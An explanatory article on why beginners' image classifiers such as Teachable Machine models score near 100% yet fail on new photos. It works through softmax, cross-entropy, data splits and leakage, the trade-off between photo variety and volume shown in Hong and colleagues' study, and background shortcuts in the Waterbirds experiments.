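# Why a beginner's image classifier can be confidently wrong: data variety, class imbalance and leakage

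## How a small image classifier is built and scored

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ripe banana" and "unripe banana". A person collects example photos, labels each one with its class, and starts a training procedure that adjusts numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly agree with the labels, so nobody has to write rules for telling the classes apart. Large research groups do this with millions of images, but a beginner can do it with a few hundred in a few minutes. The beginner's classifier will often score close to 100% on its test, then fail on the same objects in the next room. This happens mostly because of how the beginner took the photos and chose the ones for the test. The causes are hard to follow without some idea of how a classifier is trained and scored.

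Many beginners start with Teachable Machine, a free website from Google. The user names some classes, holds objects up to a webcam or uploads picture files, and presses a button. Its developers, Chen, Pitaru and colleagues, counted over 182,000 users in 201 countries (*Teachable Machine*, 2020). The tool is still available, and an Ohio State University page from late August 2026, *Explore Machine Learning with Google Teachable Machine*, recommends it to students for sorting images, sounds and body poses. All the training runs in the browser on the user's own computer, according to *A Beginner’s Guide to Teachable Machine*, which advises at least 100 examples per class. As an example, we can follow one mug photo from a user who photographs a mug, a spoon and a key 100 times each.

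### From pixels to features

A digital photo is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. Teachable Machine first crops and resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. It is hard to classify a picture directly from these numbers, because moving the mug a few centimetres to the left changes a large share of them, although the mug is the same. Three hundred photos are far too few to train a large network from scratch to handle such changes.

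The tool gets round the problem by using a *backbone*, a network already trained on a large image collection. The backbone turns a photo into a much shorter list of numbers, called its *features*. Teachable Machine uses MobileNet, which is compact enough to run on a phone. According to Coral's *Embedded Teachable Machine*, MobileNet was originally trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object, including cats, cars and fruit. Through that training it developed internal measurements of texture, colour and shape that are also useful for recognizing mugs and keys. A typical backbone of this size produces roughly a thousand features per photo.

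The list is also called an embedding vector. Kode With Klossy's *Image Classification Lab*, a beginners' coding lesson, compares it to a fingerprint. Each photo does get its own list, but unlike fingerprints, the lists are useful because similar photos get similar ones. Two pictures of the mug from slightly different angles end up close together, and a picture of the key ends up further away. The features describe the whole picture, and nothing in the list marks which numbers came from the mug and which from the table under it.

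Reusing a trained network in this way is called *transfer learning*. Google's documentation for a related product, *MediaPipe Model Maker*, describes it as removing the last few layers, which sort data into the original categories, and rebuilding them for the new categories. This takes less time and data than training a whole network. For example, *A Smartphone-Based Skin Disease Classification Using MobileNet CNN* (2019) removed MobileNet's final classification layer, froze the other layers so that training could not alter them, and trained a new last layer on pictures of skin diseases. Teachable Machine modifies the last two layers, according to *A deep learning-based algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis detection in chest radiography*, which used the tool on chest X-rays. Google has published little more than that about the architecture, as *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Models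 for Image Detection of Colonic Polyps* also notes.

*Exploring Machine Teaching with Children* (2021) describes the simpler method used in version 1.0 of the tool, which compared the embedding vector of a new image with the vectors of the training examples and picked the closest class. The present version instead trains a small classifier on top of the features, but it still depends on closeness, so a new photo gets a sensible answer if its features resemble those of the right training photos.

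### From features to percentages

In its simplest form the new part is a single layer that computes one score per class. For the mug class the score is

score(mug) = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where f₁ to fₙ are the features of the photo, and the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b are numbers that training sets. A positive weight makes a feature count towards "mug", a negative weight makes it count against. The spoon and the key have weights of their own. With a thousand features and three classes that comes to about 3,000 adjustable numbers, very few beside the millions inside the backbone.

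Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a formula called *softmax* converts them to percentages. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

share of class k = e^(score of k) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Suppose the mug photo scores 6 for mug, 1 for spoon and 0 for key. Then e⁶ is about 403.4, e¹ about 2.7 and e⁰ exactly 1, for a total of about 407.1. The mug gets 403.4 ÷ 407.1, or about 99.1%, the spoon 0.7% and the key 0.2%, so a five-point lead in the scores appears on the screen as near-certainty. The winning class's share is the model's *confidence*. Softmax can never produce exactly 100%, because every class keeps a small share, but displays round the figures. Jones's *Classroom activities to discuss machine learning accuracy and ethics*, a teacher's account of using Teachable Machine with 13- and 14-year-olds,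 shows a photo of a saluki with a prediction of 100 percent. The other breeds still have shares, but they are too small for the display.

The shares must add up to 100% over the classes that the user taught, so the classifier cannot answer "none of these". *Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) demonstrates this with a Teachable Machine model that has two classes, a plant and a charger. It classified a photo of a tree as 72% plant and 28% charger. That answer is defensible, since a tree is a plant, but a shoe or a face would also have received two percentages adding up to 100. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 1, −4 and −5 give the same 99.1% as scores of 6, 1 and 0. Low scores for every class would suggest that the photo fits none of them well, but the division removes that information. A high percentage for "mug" therefore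 means only that the photo looks much more like a mug than like a spoon or a key, and it can mislead badly on unfamiliar pictures.

### What training changes

At the start the weights are arbitrary and so are the percentages. Training needs a single number for how wrong they are, and the usual choice is *cross-entropy loss*. In words: for each training photo, look up the share that the model assigned to the correct class, and charge a penalty that is close to zero when the share is close to 100% and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. In symbols, with N photos and pᵢ for the share that photo i's correct class received,

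loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The photo above, at 99.1% for mug, costs about 0.009 if it does show the mug. Had the same percentages come out for a photo of the key, which received only 0.2%, the cost would be about 6.0. An even three-way split costs 1.1 whatever the object is. Confident mistakes are by far the most expensive, and training works hardest on them.

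The procedure takes a small batch of photos, computes the loss, and works out which direction to change each weight to lower the loss. It moves each weight a small step in its own direction, then repeats with the next batch. Teachable Machine's default is 16 photos per batch. One pass through all the training photos is an epoch, and users commonly run many. *Feasibility of the Machine Learning Network to Diagnose Tympanic Membrane Lesions*, which applied the tool to pictures of eardrums, tried settings from 50 to 250 epochs.

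The loss is calculated only from the labels and the predicted percentages, so it doesn't measure whether the classifier used the object or its background. If the user photographed the mug on a kitchen worktop and the key on a desk, weights on features of the worktop will lower the loss just as well as weights on features of handles and rims. They may quite possibly lower it more, because the worktop fills more of the picture. A feature that predicts the label in the collected data but does not define the object is called a *shortcut*.

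### Three jobs for the photos

A classifier's score on its own training photos is almost useless as evidence of how well it will classify new ones, because training has adjusted the weights to fit those photos. Practitioners therefore divide their images into three sets. They use the *training set* to fit the weights and the *validation set* to guide choices made by a person or a program, such as how long to train. They keep the *test set* out of both steps and use it only at the end to score the classifier.

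*Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) properly separates the images used for training, for deciding when to stop training, and for testing. The study set aside 20% of its training images as validation data and stopped training once accuracy on them had not improved for 50 epochs, or after 100 epochs in total. It then scored every finished model on the same 900 test images.

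Teachable Machine divides the images more simply, using a random 85% for training and keeping back the other 15%, which is 45 photos out of 300. The tool's explanation, which a Brazilian school project copied into *Questions about Teachable Machine*, calls these "test" samples and says they "are never used to train the model". Several medical studies that used the tool call the same 15% validation data. Which name is right depends on what the user does next. The polyp study used a batch size of 32 instead of the default 16, and a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.0001 instead of the default 0.001, because these had given higher accuracy in earlier trials. This is a normal way to choose settings. But a user who tries six settings and keeps the one with the best score on the 45 photos has used them as a validation set, and that score is likely to be a little too high, because it was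 the best of the six partly by luck.

*Leakage* means that test images, or near-copies of them, reach the training set, so the test score overstates performance on new pictures. Randomly splitting near-identical webcam frames between the training and test sets makes this likely.

### Reading the score

Suppose the user tests the classifier on 100 new photos: 60 of the mug, 30 of the spoon and 10 of the key. A *confusion matrix* shows the results, with a row for each actual class and a column for each predicted class. The figures here are invented.

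| Actual object | Answer: mug | Answer: spoon | Answer: key | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 58 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| Spoon | 2 | 27 | 1 | 30 |
| Key | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal and total 58 + 27 + 4 = 89. Accuracy is the share of all the test photos that the classifier labeled correctly, here 89%. It is also called *aggregate accuracy* because it pools every class into one figure. *Recall* is calculated separately for each row, as the share of the photos showing that class that the classifier labeled correctly. It is 58 ÷ 60, or 97%, for the mug; 27 ÷ 30, or 90%, for the spoon; and 4 ÷ 10, or 40%, for the key. A user who looked only at the 89% would not learn that the classifier misses the key more often than it finds it, because ten photos have little effect on an average over a hundred.

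Recall is often confused with *precision*, which is calculated down a column. Precision is the share of photos labelled as keys that were keys, here 4 out of 6. A lesson from the Google News Initiative on detecting amber mining reports 97% for both, but the two figures measure different things. The classifier found 97% of the mining images (recall), and 97% of the images it flagged showed mining (precision).

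Teachable Machine can compute the matrix, but a beginner could easily miss it. Design students doing the exercise *Workshop* reach it by opening a menu marked "advanced" and then a panel marked "under the hood". The panel also offers "accuracy per class", which is another name for recall. A weak row in the matrix can have several causes, and one of the first to check is *class imbalance*, which means that the classes have unequal numbers of training images. Jones introduces it to his pupils by asking how likely a model is to identify a saluki if it was trained on 10 salukis and 30 other dogs.

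All of these figures are somewhat uncertain because the number of test photos is small. A classifier that gets 6% of photos wrong in the long run will still get all 45 of Teachable Machine's held-back photos right about one time in sixteen, so a perfect score on 45 photos does not establish that the classifier is perfect. More test photos reduce this uncertainty. The figures also assume that the test photos come from the same source as the pictures the classifier will meet in use, with the same mix of objects, rooms, cameras and light, and more photos of the same kind do not help if that assumption is false. If the user took all 300 photos at one table on one afternoon, the random 15% may estimate performance at that table on that afternoon very well, but it gives no information about performance in another room.

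The direct remedy is to test on pictures from a different source. *Empowering healthcare professionals with no-code artificial intelligence platforms for model development* describes training Teachable Machine on published images of white blood cells from one make of laboratory scanner, then running an additional test on images from different sources. In a UT Austin exercise, students train a model on their own objects, then test it on two pictures of a similar object found online. In the worked example, which uses a cup, the model labelled one of the online cups correctly, but with a lower percentage than before, and labelled the other a book. Two pictures are too few to support a general conclusion, but the exercise offers a plausible guess that the training photos may have included no cup with a logo and no cup against a different background.

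## One hundred beginners photograph three objects: variety against volume

The *volume* of a training set is the number of images in it. Its *variety* is how many different objects, places, angles and lighting conditions those images show. Holding down a webcam button produces many images in seconds but hardly any variety. In *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020) recorded how much volume and variety beginners supply when they work alone in their own surroundings.

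The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid online jobs, and analysed photos taken by 100 of them. Only one of them claimed extensive knowledge of machine learning. Another 48 said they understood it broadly, 45 knew the term but not what the technology is for, and the other six had never come across it. Each participant chose three objects of the same kind, such as three cereal boxes or three spices, and photographed them with a phone. They first took 15 photos for a general model that had not been trained on their objects, mostly to practise using the app. Next, they took 30 training photos and five test photos of each object, for a total of 90 training photos and 15 test photos. They then started over, taking another 90 training photos and 15 test photos.

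Participants were told to build a recogniser that would work "anywhere, anytime, for anyone", and were promised a $2 bonus for passing a robustness test and $3 more for beating the first attempt. There was no real robustness test, only a check of photo quality, because people who photograph different objects cannot share a test. The software used transfer learning, training a new last layer on Google's Inception V3 for 500 steps for each participant. During testing, participants saw the predicted label but no percentage.

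### What the beginners varied

Two researchers then went through the photos and noted whether each person had varied the object's size in the picture, the viewpoint, the location and the illumination. They set a low bar, since two differing photos of one object were enough to count. The numbers of people in the first round were:

| What the person varied | Training photos | Test photos |
|---|---|---|
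| Size of the object in the picture | 65 | 57 |
| Viewpoint | 63 | 49 |
| Location | 39 | 21 |
| Illumination | 19 | 6 |
| Nothing | 23 | 30 |

Most of the 100 beginners moved the phone, but far fewer moved the object to another place. Only four changed the light without changing the location, and only 11 varied all four things.

Some of the 23 who varied nothing did so on purpose. Five said that consistency mattered, and one described the aim as "Keeping the pictures the same." A classifier does work best on pictures that resemble its training photos, but the pictures it is given later will vary, so the training photos should too. Eight of the 23 varied nothing even though they reported a broad understanding of machine learning.

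Other participants focused on showing the label clearly. Nearly everyone (98 people) included the logo or label, and it appeared in about 85% of the average person's photos. Some assumed that the program would read the text. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared several computer models of how people choose examples for teaching. Models that selected examples that were representative as a set, with or without added diversity, matched human judgments better than models that selected only for typicality or only for diversity.

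### Why a narrow test gives a high score

Hong and colleagues scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The key in the earlier confusion matrix, with a precision of 4 out of 6 and a recall of 4 out of 10, has an F1 of 0.5. The participants' first models averaged 0.746 and their second models 0.749, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing among three objects would give about 0.33.

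After the first test, the researchers asked participants what they would do differently. Twenty-two would have changed nothing, and their models had an average F1 of 0.981. One mistake in 15 photos lowers F1 to about 0.93, so most of these people must have seen a perfect result, which made their answer reasonable. However, they had chosen their own test photos, taken soon after the training photos and of the same three objects, and 79 of the 100 participants did not vary the location in their tests. Hong and colleagues were not surprised that these people were satisfied, because the tests had not been thorough.

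Easy objects could also explain part of the gap. Among the participants whose models scored lower, 38 had chosen spices, and the researchers suspect that some people's objects were too similar. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

The second attempt was a chance to add variety to the training photos, and 22 other participants said they would. Thirteen of them added a new kind of variation, five may have varied the same things more strongly, and four did neither. Across all 100 people, the only statistically significant difference between the two training sets was that fewer people varied the background the second time. Hong and colleagues suspect that participants were making their training photos more like their test photos to score better. That would have been a sensible response to the feedback, since a new background takes effort and cannot improve a score on photos that all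 show the old one. Fatigue is another possible reason, as everyone had already taken 120 photos.

The study offers little evidence about which habits produced good models. A regression on the participants' photographing habits explained only 28% of the differences in score. Participants who took more training photos against plain backgrounds tended to score lower, and those who varied the light exposure tended to score higher, although only four people did so. Each person also set their own test, so someone with a better model could score lower because their test was harder. One participant did learn something useful from a mistake. Their model had trouble with the curry, and they suspected the black stove behind it, which may have looked like the black cap on the cumin.

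In Machine Learning for Kids' *Teaching students that increasing training data diversity often improves accuracy*, Dale Lane, who volunteers in schools and code clubs, describes pupils who train a model to play rock, paper, scissors from webcam photos of their hands. The impatient ones hold a hand fairly still and keep pressing the camera button. Others photograph both hands at various distances, directions and angles. Models trained on the less varied photos make more mistakes, particularly when pupils play each other's games and hold their hands differently. Swapping games gives each pupil a tester with different habits, which Hong's participants lacked. This is a classroom observation, not an experiment. Lane gives no counts, and pupils who take care over their photos may take care over other things too.

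A more recent study of beginners has the same problem with its scores. Živković, Živković and Radojević (2025), in *Using Image Classification to Teach Machine Learning to Gifted Elementary School Students*, followed four students aged 13 and 14 who built seven Teachable Machine models, mostly with 100 to 150 images per class. The students reported accuracies between 84% and 96% from the tool's built-in validation. According to the study, they varied lighting, background and angles. Yet the highest accuracy, 96%, came from the model for rock types, which they photographed outdoors in natural light and in fixed positions. Živković and colleagues credit consistent lighting and clean backgrounds with raising accuracy, which I think is only partly right.

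Consistent photos do raise the tool's accuracy figure, because the photos it holds back for testing are consistent in the same way, but that figure doesn't show whether the rock model works indoors. By contrast, one student wrote in a journal that a model that confused smiles with neutral faces improved significantly after the group added a greater variety of pictures.

### What one more near-identical frame is worth

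While the first model was training, the participants in Hong's study also picked their best 20 of the 30 photos of each object, then the best 5 of those, then the best 1. *Training with Less*, a 2024 master's paper by Zamiri Zeraati, Hong and colleagues, retrained the models on each selection. The median F1 was 0.866 with 30 photos per object, 0.866 with 20, 0.863 with 5 and 0.736 with 1. The typical participant's model therefore did almost as well on their own test with 15 photos in total as with all 90.

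The largest group, 34 people, had models whose accuracy stayed about the same at every training set size, down to a single photo per object. Their photos barely varied, and the training and test photos closely resembled each other. Another 32 people had models that lost accuracy as the training sets shrank. They had varied their training photos more, mainly by changing the angle. For 13 people, accuracy dropped and then recovered with a smaller set, often because their sets contained dark, cropped or unclear photos and one good photo worked better than several poor ones.

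Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of repetition. If a pollster interviews 30 people in each of ten streets, and neighbours tend to give similar answers, the 300 interviews contain less information than 300 interviews with people from all over the country. For photos, the street becomes a *session*, one run of photographing in one place, light and camera position. The effective number of images is

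n_eff = N ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

where N is the total number of images, k is the number per session, and r is the similarity of two images from the same session. An r of 0 means that they are no more alike than images from different sessions, and an r of 1 means that they are identical for this purpose.

The formula comes from asking how uncertain an average is. If single images have variance σ², the average of k images from one session has variance

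(σ² ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

because each image varies along with the k − 1 others. Independent images would give σ² ÷ k. The bracket is therefore the factor by which repetition inflates the variance, and dividing N by it gives the number of independent images that would do the same job.

Suppose r is 0.95, an assumed value for a webcam pointed at an object that does not move. Then 300 frames from one session count as 300 ÷ 285.05, or about 1 independent frame. Taking 3,000 frames in that session would still give a count of about 1. Taking 30 frames in each of ten sessions raises the count for 300 frames to 300 ÷ 28.55, or about 10.5. Turning the object and moving the camera lowers r, but even with r at 0.5, 300 frames from one session count as only about 2.

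The formula is only a guide for networks, because it describes estimating an average, which is a different task from training a classifier. A few extra frames can include a sharper picture or a slightly different angle that helps separate two classes. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found a clear gain when they went from one photo per object to five, and almost none from five to thirty.

The results also depended on the test. The researchers compared the participants' selections with those of Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that gave diversity as a reason for its choices. On the test right after selection, Copilot's sets of five did worse, with a median F1 of 0.786 against 0.863. The researchers then added the test photos from before training and from the second attempt. On this wider test, Copilot's sets of 20 and 5 did better than the participants' own, although its single photos did worst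 of all. A user who tests under only one set of conditions could easily conclude that variety makes a classifier worse.

### Variety in one class only

In Hong's study, 47 people varied some aspect of their photos for one or two of their objects but not for all three. Most of these inconsistencies were in viewpoint or size, but ten people were inconsistent about location. Inconsistent variety can be worse than none, because it creates a new shortcut.

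If the user photographs both the mug and the key 100 times each at one desk, the background can't help the classifier tell them apart. Suppose the user instead moves only the mug for variety, taking 20 photos of it in each of five places, including the desk. Then 100 of the 120 desk photos show the key, and every photo taken elsewhere shows the mug. Because only the mug's background varies, the classifier learns to associate the other four places with the mug, so it will tend to label a key on the kitchen worktop as a mug.

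Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this effect on chest X-rays. They trained models on one hospital's X-rays, then on those plus a second hospital's, and tested on both hospitals each time. They measured worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of hospital and diagnosis that the model handled worst. Adding the second hospital's X-rays lowered it in 43% of the comparisons, even though the tests included X-rays from that hospital. The hospitals had different shares of sick patients, so in the combined data, signs of which hospital had taken an X-ray helped to predict the disease. In 37 of the 47 cases that got worse, accuracy rose on the X-rays where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell on those where it gives the wrong one.

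Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, found a similar link in X-rays from two scanners at a single hospital. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung and scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model trained on all the training data reached 0.796 overall, but only 0.636 on images from the first scanner and 0.525 on images from the second. The overall figure can exceed both because 74 of the 77 positive test images came from the first scanner. By those counts, a program that looked only at which scanner took the picture would reach about 0.73. The 0.525 is very uncertain because it rests on just three positive images.

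The fix is to photograph the mug, the spoon and the key in every place. Ten photos of each object in each of ten places is still 300 in total. At r = 0.95, each class then counts as about 10.5 images instead of about 1, and the place no longer predicts the label.

### Whether more photos help

Adding photos is the remedy most beginners think of, and it often works. Compton and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of adding a second hospital's images came from numbers alone by cutting the combined collection to the size of the original. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of the comparisons instead of 43%, so some of the gains had come from having more images. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025), which trained a network to outline farm fields, found steady improvement as the collection grew from 45,000 images to 150,000 and then 636,000. It also found that the more diverse of two 45,000-image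 collections did better, though according to the paper they also differed in resolution and labelling.

In other cases, adding images stops helping early. *Tobler's First Law in GeoAI* (2025) trained a terrain detector on random subsets of a 9,000-image set, and accuracy levelled off from about 3,000. The paper's explanation is that once a set has enough images to represent the range of its source, more from that source add little. In Sourget's study, training on the men's X-rays alone, about half of the images, gave an AUC of 0.813, against 0.796 for the whole set. The gap is too small to mean much, but doubling the data brought no obvious improvement.

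*Trainspotting* (2026), which builds 3D models of objects from photographs, directly compares variety against volume. Training only on objects in a fixed setting gave lower accuracy than training on a random mixture half the size. The model trained on objects in a fixed setting scored 78.4 on new objects of that kind and 58.0 on objects that appear in different surroundings. Reconstructing an object's shape is a different task from naming the object, so these figures do not apply to a mug classifier, but a beginner should expect the same pattern.

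Someone who wants a classifier for mugs in general, not just their own, also has to choose between many mugs and many views of a few mugs. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, started from head-camera pictures of infants' mealtimes, where a single object made up on average 48% of an infant's views of its category. They then trained three small networks on sets with equal numbers of images, some dominated by many different views of a few objects and others spread evenly over the objects. The sets dominated by a few objects gave slightly better results on objects the networks had never seen, in every combination tested.

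This complicates the usual advice to collect as many different objects as possible. But it does not justify holding down the webcam button to collect many near-identical images, because both kinds of set contained varied views. Ramirez and colleagues also trained their networks from scratch, and a classifier built on a pretrained network may behave differently.

Formulas can score the diversity of an image collection, but they are not yet a reliable guide to which photos to collect. Selva and Vittayaareekul (2025), in *Exploring the Efficacy of Meta-Learning*, found that one score accounted for 15% to 42% of the differences in accuracy between vision models. Sourget and colleagues found only weak links between most of their image-based scores and performance. The exception measured how close the training images were to the test images, so it can't be calculated without the test images. For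 a few hundred photos, it is simpler to count the different places, lighting conditions and objects.

A user can also measure whether more photos would help. MIT's course notes *Dataset Creation and Curation* suggest training on random subsets of growing size, starting with 10% of the data, and scoring each model on the same validation set. More photos of the same kind will probably help if accuracy is still climbing at the full size, and probably won't if it has flattened. The validation photos have to come from places not in the training set. Otherwise accuracy may flatten only because the test is easy, as it was for the 34 people who needed one photo per object.

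### What flips and crops can replace

*Augmentation* means having a program make altered copies of the training photos, such as mirror images, crops, small rotations, and brighter or darker versions. It takes little effort and can replace some kinds of variety. Crops move the object around the frame and make it look closer. Brightness changes imitate a different exposure. A mirror image turns a left hand into a right hand, which would have helped Lane's pupils. Mirroring is less useful for cereal boxes, because real boxes don't have backwards logos.

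Altered copies of the photos can't show the back of the mug if every photo shows the front, and they can't show a second mug. Brightening a picture changes all of it at once, but it doesn't shift the shadows and reflections as moving a lamp would. Most importantly, the desk under the key is still there after a flip, a rotation or a brightness change, and even a crop usually leaves some of it. Making ten altered copies of each of 300 webcam frames is more like taking 3,000 frames in one session than like holding ten new sessions.

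Compton and colleagues augmented their images with flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees and crops in all their training, but the link between hospital and disease still hurt performance. They did not train without augmentation, so their results cannot show how much it helped. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work in which augmentation improved results on new images even when the training set stayed the same size, and they note that nobody has fully explained why.

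Image generators can make much bigger changes than a flip, including whole new scenes. *Diffuse the object, keep its label* (2026) used a few photographs to generate training images for detectors that find objects in vegetation. Nearly all the detectors scored at least 0.99 on generated images not used in training. On real images, they scored between 0.05 and 0.62 on a related measure. Generated variety may still be useful, but only testing on real photos can show whether it helped.

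Another approach is to remove the background instead of varying it. *VisionAId* (2026) is an Android app that helps people with visual impairments find their own keys or wallet. Its backbone is much newer than Inception V3, but the user still has to film each object from several angles and distances. The app then cuts the object out of each selected frame before computing the features, so the features for a key are less likely to include the table under it. If the app finds no object to cut out, it uses the original picture with its background.

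## Birds on the wrong background: how a shortcut hides in a good score

Photographing every object in every place stops the background from predicting the label. If a user doesn't do this, the mistake rarely shows in the test score. Lessons about the problem often begin with a story about tanks. Machine Learning for Kids' *Confused* is a 45-minute activity in which students train a fruit classifier on a deliberately poor set of photos, then test it in Scratch, a programming tool for children. The photos recreate what the teachers' notes call "the Russian Tank problem". In the usual version of the story, researchers train a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It gets every test photo right, then does no better than chance on new photos from the army. The researchers discover that the network has only learned to recognise the weather, because they photographed the tanks on cloudy days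 and the empty forest on sunny days.

This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story from the early 1990s onwards, found no first-hand report of it. The versions also contradict each other. In some, the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others the clue is the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention such a failure. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a speculative question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Another popular example, a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow, did exist, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice.

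Neither story shows how many errors backgrounds cause in a classifier trained the ordinary way. To measure that, someone has to control the backgrounds and count the errors.

### Four groups of birds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a set of pictures called Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull or a mallard, or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

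The other 5% are *conflict images*, whose background points to the wrong class. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four *groups*. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list how many training pictures each group has:

| Group | Training pictures | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
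| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used pretrained network, on these pictures in the ordinary way. Its overall accuracy on test pictures was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The two figures can be so far apart because the average gives little weight to the groups that are rare in training. In the test set, half of the landbirds are on water and half of the waterbirds are on land, so those groups have enough pictures for their accuracy to be measured properly. A plain count of correct answers would therefore give conflict images half the weight. Sagawa and colleagues instead calculated each group's accuracy, then averaged the four figures using the shares in the table. The resulting 97.3% is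 an estimate of the model's accuracy on new pictures with the same mix as the training set. Waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of that average, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 98.8%.

Suppose a test has 950 matching images and 50 conflict images. A model that uses only the background gets all the matching images right and all the conflict images wrong, so it scores 95%. Another model ignores the background and recognises the bird 94% of the time in both groups, so it scores 94%. A user who compares the two scores will keep the wrong model. In a place where half the images are conflict images, the background model would score 50% and the other would still score 94%.

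A beginner's test is usually worse at catching this. If 5% of 300 photos are conflict images, the 45 that Teachable Machine holds back for testing will include about two. If the user photographed the mug only on the worktop and the key only on the desk, the test set contains none, and a model that uses only the background scores 100%.

Waterbirds is artificial, but Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in real photographs of celebrities. A model trained to recognise blond hair was 94.8% accurate overall but 41.1% accurate on its worst group. Most of the blond people in that collection are women, and blond men appear in only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photos.

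### Why training picks up the background first

A model with only two features is enough to show how this happens. Let b be the background, worth 3 for water and −3 for land, and let o be the bird itself, worth 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The bird always agrees with the label, and the background agrees 95% of the time. The background gets the larger value because it usually fills more of the picture. The model computes

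score = w_b × b + w_o × o

share for waterbird = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

This is softmax for two classes, with the score standing for the difference between the two class scores. Both weights start at zero, so every picture gets 50% for each class. With cross-entropy loss, one training step changes each weight by

rate × average of (share given to the wrong class × label × feature)

where the label is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The share given to the wrong class is 0.5 for every picture at the start, so with a rate of 1 the first step gives

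w_b = 0.5 × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

w_o = 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5

The background is the less reliable clue, but its weight grows much faster because its larger values triple the step. Its errors then reduce the step by only a tenth, from 1.5 to 1.35.

A waterbird on land scores 1.35 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −3.55, so the model gives "landbird" a probability of about 97%, although the bird clue was right in every training picture. For a waterbird on water, the score is 4.55 and the model gives the correct class about 99%.

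A shortcut is most dangerous when it is both reliable and easy to pick up. The result here depends on the assumption that the background feature is three times as large as the bird feature. If both were 1 or −1, the first step would give the background a weight of 0.45 and the bird a weight of 0.5, and the model would barely get the conflict image right.

### What longer training does

In this toy model, more training fixes the problem. After the first step, the conflict images, which are 5% of the pictures, account for about 95% of the loss, so later steps mostly lower the background weight and raise the bird weight. After ten steps, the model still gives the wrong class a probability of about 76% on a conflict image. After 23 steps, it classifies every picture correctly. If training continues, the background weight settles near 0.49 while the bird weight keeps growing, more and more slowly.

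Sagawa and colleagues' network also improved with training, but much less. After one pass through the training pictures, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and its aggregate accuracy was 93.8%. After 300 passes, these had risen to the 60.0% and 97.3% reported above. By then the network classified all the training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but it had not learned a rule that worked on new exceptions like these.

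The toy model can get a conflict image right only by relying more on the bird. A large network has millions of weights, so it can also lower the loss on one picture by using details found only in that picture, such as a particular branch behind a gull. It can memorise 56 exceptions this way fairly easily. The memorised details don't recur in new pictures, so the network relies on the background again. Memorising would explain why accuracy on the rare group was perfect in training and poor in the test.

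A beginner's classifier can do this too. It has roughly a thousand features per photo and only a few hundred photos, so it can easily memorise a handful of exceptions even if the backbone never changes.

Preventing memorisation does not help on its own. Sagawa and colleagues also trained with a strong penalty on large weights, which stops a network from fitting every picture. With ordinary training, the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.7% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures. A model that cannot fit every picture can keep its average loss low by getting the smallest group wrong.

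### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

Backgrounds carry information about the class even in ordinary photographs, where nobody has pasted in the objects. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much. They took images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. They removed the objects and trained models on the backgrounds alone. These models classified about 40% to 50% of the test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

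That shows only that the information is there. To see whether models use it when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues pasted each object onto a background from another image of the same class, then onto one from a random class. Both versions have the same rough edges from cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy comes from the class information in the background. Switching to random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 13 to 22 percentage points in models trained on the nine classes and by 6 to 14 points in models pretrained on all of ImageNet. Among the pretrained models, a small version of MobileNet, the family of networks that Teachable Machine uses, had the largest drop, from 69.7% to 56.1%.

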